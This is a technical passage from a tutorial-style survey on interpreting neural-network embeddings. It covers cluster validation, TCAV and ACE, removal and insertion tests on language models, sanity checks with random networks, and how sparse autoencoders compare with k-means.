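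The embedding had lost most of the relationships between cell types. Lung fibroblasts, a kind of connective-tissue cell, have several subtypes that blend into one another, but Islander split them into separate clusters. It also broke up the gradual change from earlier to later weeks of development. The positions of the clusters were largely arbitrary. Wang and colleagues trained Islander three times, with almost the same scores each time, and found as many as 14 cell types among the five nearest neighbours of one fibroblast subtype across the three runs.

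The problem became clear when Wang and colleagues scored the same lung embeddings against 14 broad cell types instead of 144 narrow ones. Islander's overall score was 0.52, below the 0.56 of principal components and well below the 0.70 of the best method. An embedding that kept related types together would have scored higher. The same test is easy to apply to documents whose labels form a hierarchy, such as subjects within larger fields.

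Wang and colleagues also proposed a new measure, scGraph, which compares the distances between cell types in an embedding with those found within each batch separately. On this measure, Islander came last on all 11 collections, with scores from −0.34 to 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. They point out that scGraph is also biased, because it takes its reference distances from principal components and so favours embeddings that resemble them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* reports that existing measures each capture only part of an embedding's quality and often rank methods differently.

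The lung cells also show that differences between batches can reflect biology, because different batches came from different stages of development. A method that mixed them thoroughly would score well for removing the batch effect while erasing the development that biologists wanted to study. Deciding whether a batch difference is technical or biological requires knowing how the researchers collected the cells, since this cannot be determined from the embeddings alone.

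## Testing whether the model uses the distinctions the clusters show

A cluster can be well separated and correctly named even if the model ignores the property that defines it. The last layer of a classifier is the easiest place to see why. With two classes, the answer depends only on the embedding $x$ through

$$(w_1-w_2)\cdot x$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights for the two classes. In 768 dimensions this is a single direction, and embeddings can differ along the other 767 without any effect on the answer. K-means groups by distance, whether or not the classifier uses the directions in which the inputs differ. Suppose that indoor and outdoor photographs of dogs form two clusters whose centroids differ by $\delta$. Moving a photograph from one centroid to the other changes the quantity above by $(w_1-w_2)\cdot\delta$, which can be zero however far apart the centroids are.

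### Sensitivity, removal and insertion

In an inner layer, the rest of the network is not linear, so the weights alone don't settle the matter. The analyst has to change the embedding and observe the output. There are three common ways to do this, where $h$ is the model's score for some answer, $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the cluster, and $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are two centroids:

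| Test | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | $\nabla h(x)\cdot v$ | Would a small step in the cluster's direction change the score? |
| Removal | $x-(x\cdot v)\,v$ | Does the answer change without the cluster's direction? |
| Insertion | $x+(\mu_b-\mu_a)$ | Does an input from cluster $a$ get the answers typical of cluster $b$? |

Sensitivity takes little compute but measures only the effect of very small changes. Removal is more direct, but an unchanged output is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the distinction, because the model may have the same information elsewhere, such as at another word's position. Insertion comes closest to testing the distinction between two clusters. The analyst can also insert content into the input, as Kroeger and Bindschaedler did when they recoloured the patches on their cat and dog pictures.

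None of these tests shows whether a cluster's name is correct. In the patch experiment, moving an embedding from the "dogs" group to the "cats" group would probably change the network's answer, even though the groups reflected blue and red patches. Removal and insertion can also create embeddings unlike those the model normally produces, so a changed answer may only mean that the embedding was damaged. Making the same change with other directions helps to rule this out.

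### The TCAV score

The best-known early method for testing clusters, ACE, relies on a sensitivity score called TCAV. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV to measure how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a class such as "zebra":

1. Collect images that show the concept and some random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary.
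3. For each image of the class, calculate the sensitivity of the class's score to that direction.
4. Report the share of images for which the sensitivity is positive.

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of zebra images. The size of the increase doesn't count, so a concept that raises the zebra score only slightly for every image gets a perfect TCAV score.

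High scores can also arise by chance. If the output were a linear function of the layer's activations, the gradient would be the same for every image, and even a random direction would score 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This test eliminated a spurious result in which "dotted" scored high for zebras in one layer.

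They also tested TCAV in a case where they could check what the networks used. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, and the captions were more reliable for some networks than for others. To find out how much each network relied on the captions, they measured its accuracy on pictures without them. For cabs, the networks had relied mainly on the picture, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, some networks had relied more on the caption, and the scores varied accordingly. This is good evidence for TCAV, although a picture and a caption are much easier to tell apart than two neighbouring clusters.

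### ACE

TCAV can test only concepts for which someone has collected examples. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, used clustering to find the examples automatically. They applied their method, ACE, to Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each of 100 classes, they took 50 training images and followed these steps:

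1. Divide every image into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Resize each segment to the size of a full image, with grey padding, and save its activations from an inner layer.
3. Run k-means with k=25 on all the segments from one class.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest each centroid, and drop clusters that come from only a few images.
5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, with its segments as the examples of the concept.

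They chose a late layer as a compromise, since earlier layers grouped colours and textures better and later ones grouped objects better. They also tried DBSCAN and another algorithm, but k-means followed by removing outliers worked best.

Each class starts with 7,250 segments, and the fourth step keeps at most 1,000. ACE's concepts are therefore the cores of clusters, and its results provide little information about the 86% or more of segments that it discards.

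Nearly all the photographs in the class "police van" show asphalt, so asphalt segments form a coherent cluster with an obvious name. But the word "Police" and the tyres were important to the network's answer, and asphalt was not. The asphalt cluster is good evidence about what photographs of police vans contain, but not about how the network recognizes the vans.

### Tests with people

Ghorbani and colleagues first checked whether the clusters made sense to people. Thirty participants took an intruder test like the one for topic models, with six images per question. They found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled by hand. That difference is 0.3 of a question out of 15, so the result supports the claim that ACE's clusters are about as coherent as hand-labelled concepts, but not that they are more coherent. ACE had also removed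 every segment far from a centroid, which made the intruders easier to find.

In another test, participants saw four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same class. They picked the cluster as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People evidently agreed more on which segments belonged together than on what to call them. Neither test involved the network's answers, so neither is evidence that the network uses the concepts.

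### Adding, removing and stitching concepts

To test whether the network used the concepts found by clustering, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new images from the same classes and assigned each segment to the closest concept. When they showed the network only the segments from the five most important concepts, it reached about 80% of its original accuracy. When they removed those five, it misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right.

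These results support the claim that the segments contain most of the information the network needs. They are weaker evidence for the exact ranking of the concepts, because some concepts cover more of an image than others, and hiding more of an object makes it harder to recognize. Ghorbani and colleagues also added and removed concepts in random order and in reverse order, which controls for the number of concepts but not for their area.

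They then ran an insertion test, making 100 images for each class by placing examples of its four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of the images correctly for 20 classes and more than 40% for over half the classes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. For these classes, the parts were often enough for the network to recognize the class, even though their arrangement made no sense. For example, it classified a patchwork of zebra skin as a zebra.

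For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Stitched images of jerseys were enough for the network to classify them as "basketball". Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48, which probably explains why the network learned to rely on them. Sensitivity and insertion agree, which is strong evidence that the network does use jerseys. Showing that jerseys are necessary would require removing only the jerseys from basketball photographs.

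A cluster may be important to a network's predictions even if the network doesn't use the distinction between that cluster and similar ones. For one class, ACE found separate clusters of wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high TCAV scores. This suggests that the ocean matters, but not that the network treats calm and wavy water differently. An analyst could test this by training the TCAV classifier to separate calm water from wavy water instead of from random images, which Kim and colleagues call relative TCAV. A more direct test would be to replace calm water with wavy water in the same photograph and measure how the prediction changes.

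### Removing clusters from language models

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) adapted this approach to text in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*. Their method, LACOAT, explains one prediction at a time. It first clusters the word vectors from the training texts into 400 or 600 groups by Ward's method, as in the BERT concept study. For a new text, it estimates how much each word contributed to the prediction and uses a classifier to assign each of the most important words to a cluster. ChatGPT then describes what the text and the cluster have in common.

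Four annotators judged these explanations for 50 predictions. The clusters helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases. ChatGPT's descriptions helped in only 17, made no difference in 29 and hindered understanding in 4. The assignment to clusters was also uncertain. In a test on BERT's last layer for movie reviews, the classifier chose the right cluster 68% of the time, although the right one was among its top five 94% of the time. Many of the clusters were apparently close neighbours.

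For the removal test, Yu and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, which had been further trained on each task. RoBERTa bases its answer on the vector of a special token that stands for the whole text. They subtracted the centroid of the most important cluster from this vector and ran the model again. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length instead.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers changed | Answers changed by random vectors |
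|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative movie review | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic or harmless comment | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The model clearly depends on something in the centroids, at least for the first two tasks. But a model that began giving every text the same answer would change about half its answers on a task with two equally common labels, so subtracting the centroid seems to have removed most of the information about the answer. This makes it hard to attribute the effect to a specific concept, such as praise for the actors. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the movie-review clusters were almost entirely positive or almost entirely negative, so subtracting the centroid of any other positive cluster might have changed just as many answers. For the third task, Yu and colleagues suggest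 that the relevant information is spread over several clusters.

The random control is also weak. In 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 3.6%, of its length along any given direction, including the one the classifier uses. Any vector averaged from real embeddings is likely to overlap more with the classifier's direction.

### Comparing clustering methods by removal

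*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* uses removal to compare k-means, Ward's method and a learned alternative, VQLC. In VQLC, a small network transforms each token's vector, and the result is replaced with the nearest of 400 reference vectors. A second small network then approximately reconstructs the original vector from that reference vector. The reference vectors move towards the average of the tokens assigned to them, much as centroids do in k-means. The main difference is that the first network can reshape the space to suit the grouping. On 500,000 tokens, VQLC took about two minutes longer than k-means but needed a seventh of the memory.

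The comparison covers four models and three tasks: movie reviews, toxic comments and news topics. For each text, it projects the assigned concept's direction out of the vector behind the answer and measures how much the model's confidence changes. These are the average changes over the three tasks:

| Model | VQLC | Ward | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
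| Llama 2 7B | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The choice of model matters far more than the choice of method. BERT and RoBERTa had extra training on each task, which probably concentrated the answer in a few directions, while Llama and Qwen only received instructions in a prompt. Averaged over the models, the scores are 0.34 for VQLC, 0.33 for Ward and 0.31 for k-means. About two-thirds of the gap between VQLC and k-means comes from one case, BERT on news topics. K-means also did worse with Llama, but there is little reason to avoid it elsewhere. The results don't include a test of removing random directions, so we can use them to rank the methods but not to tell how much of the change would have happened whichever directions were removed.

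Three language models also ranked the methods' concepts by how well they explained the answers to 600 texts. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and task, Ward in 3 and k-means in 1. The prompt has a field for each method's name, so it may have revealed which method produced each concept. Even if it didn't, the rankings measure how plausible an explanation sounds rather than whether the model used the concept.

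### Choosing the direction to remove

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a stricter control in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*. Their method is similar to VQLC but predicts a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's. For comparison, they removed random directions and also the direction of a different concept, one that their method had assigned to other words. Removing the concept assigned to the text's most important word lowered accuracy more than removing the different concept in 8 of 9 cases, which is better evidence that the effect is specific to that concept. However, they measured the accuracy of a separate classifier trained on the embeddings, not of the model's own answers, so their test shows what information the direction held but not that the model used it.

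Removal can also go wrong. In one of their results, it reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on movie reviews to 6%. Deleting all the information about a two-way choice should leave accuracy near 50%, so 6% means that most reviews ended up on the wrong side of the boundary.

One possible cause is the direction that all embeddings share. Suppose that an embedding has two coordinates, a shared one and one for sentiment. A positive review is at (10, 2) and its concept vector is (4, 3). Projecting out the concept vector gives

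$$(10,2)-\frac{46}{25}\,(4,3)=(2.64,\,-3.52)$$

which looks like a negative review. If the average concept vector is (4, 0), subtracting it first leaves (0, 3), and projecting that out gives (10, 0), which has lost its sentiment and nothing else. It is therefore safer to subtract the overall mean from a centroid before using it as a direction.

Garg and colleagues also asked 14 people to guess RoBERTa's answers for 19 movie reviews. The participants saw only a word cloud of the cluster assigned to each review's most important word. They guessed correctly 78% of the time with the new method's clusters and 54% with Ward clusters, barely better than chance. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a cluster may strongly affect the model's answer even when readers can infer little about that answer from it.

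Scores based on removing directions can be unreliable too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined a standard set of scores for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Chanin advises against two of the scores, both of which remove directions and measure the effect on trained classifiers.

### Repeating the analysis on an untrained network

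Clusters can also appear in a network that has learned nothing, because random layers preserve much of the similarity between inputs. Let $W$ be a matrix with $m$ rows whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance $1/m$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx-Wy\rVert^2=\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

and when $m$ is large, the actual distances are close to this average. K-means will therefore find much the same clusters after such a layer as before it. Non-linear layers distort the distances, but similar inputs still tend to stay close. In a language model, every occurrence of a word also starts from the same vector, so an untrained model can easily have clusters of identical words.

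The control is to give the same network random weights and repeat the whole analysis, including the naming. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with sparse autoencoders rather than clusters. For Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they compared the trained model with the model before training and with versions given new random weights on the same scale as the trained weights. A further control replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

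A language model described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, based on examples, and then used the descriptions to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the features. For the largest model, its judgments were about as accurate with random weights as with trained ones, but close to chance with the noise. The descriptions were therefore accurate, but what they described did not depend on training.

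With random weights, features at every depth mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. A high score for descriptions doesn't reveal this difference, because a feature that responds only to the word "bank" is also easy to describe and test.

The similarity between trained and random networks doesn't always hold. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap in the smaller models, and they cite earlier research in which the scores clearly separated trained one-layer models from random ones. They also cite research on chess, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because a given concept usually appears in only a little of the text, and this sparseness correlates with meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as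 a knight fork need not be sparse.

### Repeating the analysis with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder has one set of weights that determines when each feature is active and another that holds the features' directions. Korznikov and colleagues fixed one set or the other at random values, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start. These are results for one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma-2-2B:

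| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Classification by one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random activation weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The classification score is the accuracy with which the best single feature detects a concept such as positive sentiment, where random guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing some features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. In a separate test, a language model predicted from descriptions which texts would activate a feature. Its predictions were right 88% of the time when the directions stayed close to a random start, and 90% of the time with full training.

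In the version with directions close to a random start, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a learned component of length up to 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the random part contributes only about 0.02 along any meaningful direction, so the learned part could account for most of the alignment with that direction. Completely fixed directions are therefore a better test. They did much worse at explaining variance and editing facts, but nearly as well at classification. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

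Full training was still significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Under realistic conditions, three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features but explained 71% of the variance. Similarly, a low k-means error doesn't show that the centroids correspond to real groups.

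### Using these controls for clusters

Neither study clustered embeddings, so the size of these effects for k-means is unknown. But the reasons for them also apply to clusters, and both controls are easy to adapt.

To find out what training contributed, an analyst can replace the network's weights with random ones that have the same mean and variance in each layer, as Heap and colleagues did, and then embed and cluster the same inputs. Two useful comparisons are how well the names predict new inputs and how many different words each cluster contains. If the untrained network gives equally good clusters, the names may still describe the data correctly, but they are not evidence of anything the network learned.

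To find out what k-means contributed, the analyst can pick k inputs at random as centres and assign every other input to the nearest one. These groups will often get sensible names too, much as random directions did in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study. If their names score as well as the k-means clusters' names, the scores are mainly evidence that nearby inputs are similar, not that the boundaries between clusters are in the right places.

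A trained model can use a distinction even if the same group also appears in an untrained network. Word identity, for example, is present before training, and a language model certainly uses it. Comparing the two networks therefore helps to show where a distinction came from, but it doesn't show whether the trained model uses it.

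## Features that overlap or vary continuously

A model may use a property that no cluster matches. K-means puts each input in exactly one cluster, while an embedding usually encodes many properties at once. For example, k-means has to group a negative film review with other negative reviews, with other film reviews, or only with other negative film reviews. Some properties also vary by degree, which leaves no gap for a cluster boundary to follow.

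### Two features and one cluster per input

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of positive and negative reviews of films and restaurants. The first coordinate of each embedding is about 3 for films and −3 for restaurants. The second is about 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. The reviews form four tight groups, near (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1).

With k=4, k-means returns the four combinations, such as positive film reviews. No cluster contains all the positive reviews.

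With k=2, k-means separates film reviews from restaurant reviews. This leaves an average squared error of about 1 per review, while separating positive from negative reviews would leave 9. The clusters contain no information about sentiment, although a straight line through the space would separate the two sentiments perfectly. K-means splits the reviews by subject only because subject has the larger spread. If the sentiment coordinate were 5 and −5, the same algorithm would split them by sentiment instead. If both features had the same spread, the two groupings would have equal error and the result would depend on the random seed.

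Independent yes/no features can combine in $2^m$ ways, where $m$ is the number of features. That is 1,024 combinations for ten features and over a million for 20. Few collections contain enough inputs to fill that many clusters. An analyst who uses 30 clusters will mostly see the four or five features with the largest spread, and the others will vary inside every cluster.

### Superposition

In superposition, features outnumber dimensions. Three features can share a plane, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. For an input with only one of the features, measuring the embedding along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero leaves only the feature that is present. For an input with two features, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same step leaves the right two. But if all three are present, the directions cancel out and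 the embedding is zero, the same as for an input with none. The arrangement therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which superposition arose in a small model because its features were sparse. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions, so any two interfere much less.

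Superposition makes it hard to find a single feature by clustering. Suppose each input has 20 features out of many thousands, and each feature adds a vector of length 1 in its own nearly perpendicular direction. The squared distance between two inputs is about 40 if they share no features and about 38, only 5% less, if they share one. This difference is so small that k-means will group inputs that share a feature only if they also share many others.

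### Points along a line or a ring

K-means cuts a continuous feature into segments. On a line, the ends fix the boundaries between segments, so the boundaries are stable. A ring has no ends, so when k-means cuts it into quarters with k=4, every rotation of the quarters has the same error. If two runs place the quarters at random rotations, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between them averages 0.56 and can be as low as 0.33.

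Language models seem to arrange some concepts continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of texts that differed mainly in one value, such as a temperature, a colour or a day of the week, and collected activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces. Days of the week formed a ring, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface arranged by hue and lightness.

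They also tested whether these shapes affect the model's output. Moving an activation gradually from the centroid for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday" smoothly changed the probabilities of the next words. The positions between two centroids therefore also affect the output, and a list of clusters leaves them out. Even if seven clusters matched the seven days, a reader would have to compare the distances between centroids to see that Wednesday is next to Thursday, because the cluster numbers would not show it.

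Dividing a continuum into segments can still help locate points within it, as with the 30 clusters of abstract paintings. Twelve equal arcs of a ring, for example, locate any point to within 15 degrees. Segment names should describe positions, such as "mild" and "hot". Types of conversation with a chatbot may also form a continuum. Reading inputs from both sides of a boundary helps to check for a continuum. If a reader can't tell which side the inputs came from, the boundary is probably arbitrary.

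### From one centroid to a sum of directions

One can think of k-means as a way to rebuild each embedding from a small set of parts. Let the rebuilt embedding be

$$\hat x=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,d_i$$

For k-means, $b$ is zero, the $d_i$ are the centroids, and one $z_i$ is 1 and the others are 0. The total squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ is then the k-means error.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets several parts contribute, each by a different amount. The $d_i$ are now directions of length 1, and the $z_i$ are non-negative numbers that a small network computes from $x$. Training minimizes

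$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\,R(z)$$

where the penalty $R$ grows as more of the $z_i$ become active. Some versions, known as TopK, instead keep only the largest few $z_i$ and set the rest to zero. Budd and colleagues write k-means in this form and describe an SAE as its generalization. K-means is the limiting case in which only one part may be active and its strength is fixed.

In the reviews example, $b=(-3,-1)$ and two directions, (1, 0) for films and (0, 1) for positive sentiment, are enough to represent the reviews. A positive film review is $b$ plus 6 times the first direction and 2 times the second. In general, $m$ yes/no features need only $m$ directions, compared with $2^m$ centroids.

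Training may not find this solution. If the SAE has room for one more direction, it can learn one that runs straight from (−3, −1) to (3, 1). Every review then needs at most one active direction, which the penalty favours. But the extra direction stands for "positive film review", which combines two features. An SAE can therefore mix features as clusters do, especially when it has many spare directions.

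*From Directions to Regions* describes a method between the two, which gives each region of the space its own centroid and ten directions, so that an embedding is described by its region and its position within that region. Budd and colleagues prove that, among a broad class of methods that treat each region separately, the most accurate has this general form, with principal components computed inside each region. In a small test on 100 points from three clusters, the regional method had the lowest error, followed by the SAE and then k-means. The drawback is that the directions in one region have no connection with those in another, while an SAE uses the same directions everywhere.

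*From Directions to Regions* compares regions with SAE features on two language models. Moving activations towards a region's centroid steered the output towards the intended concept better than SAE features did in most settings, often by a factor of two. On average, 75% of the SAE features active on a text were not directly interpretable from that text. But rotating the ten directions within a region leaves the fit unchanged, so only the space they span is meaningful.

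### Clustering texts by their SAE features

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) make text embeddings in which each coordinate is a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They pass each text through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features, most of which already have a short description written by a language model. They then take each feature's maximum activation over the tokens to get one embedding per text.

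To cluster the texts, they record only whether each feature is present. The similarity of two texts is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. They then group the texts with spectral clustering, which looks for groups in a network of similarities, instead of k-means. Each text still belongs to one cluster, but the analyst can first keep only the features whose descriptions resemble a query such as "step by step reasoning". In the reviews example, the analyst would delete the coordinate for films and restaurants, and clustering with k=2 would then separate the reviews by sentiment.

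Jiang and colleagues tested this on 960 generated news paragraphs that varied independently across four topics, two sentiments, two styles and three time frames (past, present or future), giving 48 combinations. Clusters of ordinary embeddings followed topic, whichever property the analyst was looking for, and so did clusters of embeddings from a model that accepts an instruction about what to compare. The SAE features separated each property better once a language model had suggested suitable queries. The paragraphs were written to differ in these ways, so real texts are likely to be harder to separate.

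They also grouped 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems into three clusters. To score the clusters, they had a language model assign each solution to one of them using only the cluster descriptions. The table gives the share of each cluster's solutions that the model assigned to that cluster.

| Clusters from ordinary embeddings | Put back | Clusters from SAE features about reasoning | Put back |
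|---|---|---|---|
| Time, distance and speed | 42% | Steps marked by words like "First" and "Then" | 75% |
| Costs, purchases and change | 94% | Steps joined by words like "so" and "since" | 55% |
| Counting objects | 98% | Direct solutions | 73% |

Guessing would put back about a third. The ordinary clusters are easier to recognize on average, but they describe what the problems are about, while the SAE clusters describe how the solutions are written. In the ordinary embedding space, the SAE clusters were only 2 to 4 standard deviations tighter than random sets of solutions, compared with 16 to 46 for the ordinary clusters, so clustering ordinary embeddings would be very unlikely to find the SAE clusters. Jiang and colleagues did not use silhouette scores because these may not reflect how useful clusters are for exploring data.

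The method failed on tweets labelled by sentiment and by emotion. Neither kind of embedding produced clusters that matched the labels, and Jiang and colleagues found no combination of queries and k that worked. They suggest that an SAE may have learned many more features for sadness than for surprise, in which case the clusters would separate kinds of sadness first. So the number of features that cover a property affects SAE clusters, much as spread affects k-means.

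### A small SAE for sorting reasoning steps

An SAE with few enough features is close to a clustering algorithm. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted a short list of the kinds of step language models take when they reason in writing. They collected 430,122 sentences of reasoning, averaged the activations within each sentence, and trained SAEs that had only 5 to 50 features and allowed at most three to be active per sentence. A language model then wrote a title and description for each feature from 100 sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 random ones from the same category.

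To choose the number of features, they averaged three scores, each based on a language model's judgements:

- Consistency: how accurately the model can tell a category's sentences from others, given only the title and description.
- Completeness: how well sentences fit the categories they were assigned to.
- Independence: the share of pairs of categories that the model judges to be clearly different.

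These are reasonable criteria for a list that people will read. Independence penalizes categories with nearly the same meaning, which a silhouette score can't detect. But the combined score still rose with the number of features, so Venhoff and colleagues looked for an elbow, which appeared at 10 to 20 features across the nine models they studied. They settled on 5 to 15 for each model. The usual objection to elbows applies here too, and the judgements were only moderately reliable, scoring about 0.5 for agreement with people on scales where 1 is perfect.

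The category names did better. A person labeled 15 categories without seeing the language model's labels. Eight of the person's labels matched the model's, six matched in part and one did not match. The person tended to describe the subject matter, such as calculating physical properties, while the model described the type of reasoning, such as applying known formulas.

Venhoff and colleagues also retrained one SAE with five seeds and found that 93% of its 15 features had a match (a direction with a cosine above 0.7) in another run. This may overstate how stable the features are. Venhoff and colleagues mention elsewhere that directions within a single SAE often had cosines near 1 with each other. If that was true of this SAE, almost any two features from different runs would count as a match. Subtracting the average direction first, or comparing how the runs sort the same sentences, would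 be a stricter test.

Steering experiments provide separate evidence that the categories matter to the models' reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues trained a steering vector for each category in models that had not yet had reasoning training. In the two model pairs they examined most closely, adding the right vector at the right moments closed about 77% of the gap in maths accuracy between these models and their reasoning-trained counterparts, compared with 20–28% for the vector of a random category. At each of these moments they used only the most active feature, so in practice they too gave each step a single category.

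### Concepts of any shape

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a densely filled region, which may be curved, rather than assuming it is either a round cluster or a direction. For each layer of nine language models, they took 100,000 tokens, reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP and ran HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 50 tokens. Each token gets a degree of membership in every concept, from 0 to 1.

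A token halfway between two dense regions may belong partly to both, but no token can belong fully to two concepts, because a token's memberships add up to at most 1. A positive film review would still go in a region for positive film reviews, if one existed. This approach therefore suits curved groups better than overlapping ones.

It also leaves out much of the data. The median share of tokens that fell in any concept was 45%, declining from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones. Leaving tokens out distorts the data less than forcing each one into a cluster, but a list of concepts that covers less than half the tokens is a poor summary of a layer. UMAP may also have exaggerated how separate the groups are.

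Specht and colleagues mainly use the concepts to compare layers and models. If $P_{ic}$ is the membership of token $i$ in concept $c$, they measure how similarly two tokens are grouped by

$$s_{ij}=1-\tfrac12\sum_c\lvert P_{ic}-P_{jc}\rvert$$

and then average the difference between the $s_{ij}$ of two layers over all pairs of tokens. One minus this average is a version of the Rand index for graded memberships. It needs no matching of concepts between layers, but it lacks the correction for chance that the ARI has. A value of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret alone, and comparisons between values are more informative.

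For almost every layer, the most similar other layer was a neighbour, as expected. An established measure that does not use concepts did equally well on this test, though its scores distinguished neighbours from other layers less sharply. A language model also labelled the concepts in two of the models. In the later layers, concepts based purely on grammar or form became less common, and concepts that combined form with meaning became more common. Dense regions there may therefore correspond to combinations of features, as the four groups of reviews do. Specht and colleagues do not compare their concepts with k-means clusters or SAE features, so it is unclear how much the extra flexibility helps.

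### Different features from different seeds

The features a large SAE learns depend partly on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. When the SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

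Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which features fail to reappear when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same GPT-2 activations. On average, a feature had a match in 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either almost all runs or almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Their descriptions were also more superficial, with 39% mentioning part of a word, compared with 11% for the stable features.

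The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features and four times as many unstable ones, because the unstable ones are rarely active. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstructed activations and GPT-2's predictions much more. An analyst can therefore train several SAEs and concentrate on the features that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from such features and explained nearly as much of the variance as before.

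Together, the unstable features spanned much the same part of the space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Different seeds seem to produce different axes for the same region. Bhalla and colleagues explain this geometrically. An SAE represents a curve with many features that each respond to one stretch of it, and there are many equally good ways to place those features, just as there are many equally good ways to cut a ring into quarters.

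In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found this overlapping coverage in every type of SAE they tried. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Reconstructing a curve took many more features than the curve had dimensions. An SAE handles overlapping features better than k-means does, but it also splits continuous ones into pieces.

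Features that cover different parts of one curve can be reunited by clustering the features instead of the inputs. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping them by the angles between their directions failed, because features for different parts of one curve can point in unrelated directions. Grouping them by how often they were active together worked much better, as did estimating a coupling for each pair. A coupling is positive if one feature makes the other more likely, and negative if it makes the other less likely, after allowing for the remaining features. Negative couplings are useful because features for different days rarely occur together but belong to the same ring.

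### When to use clusters and when to use an SAE

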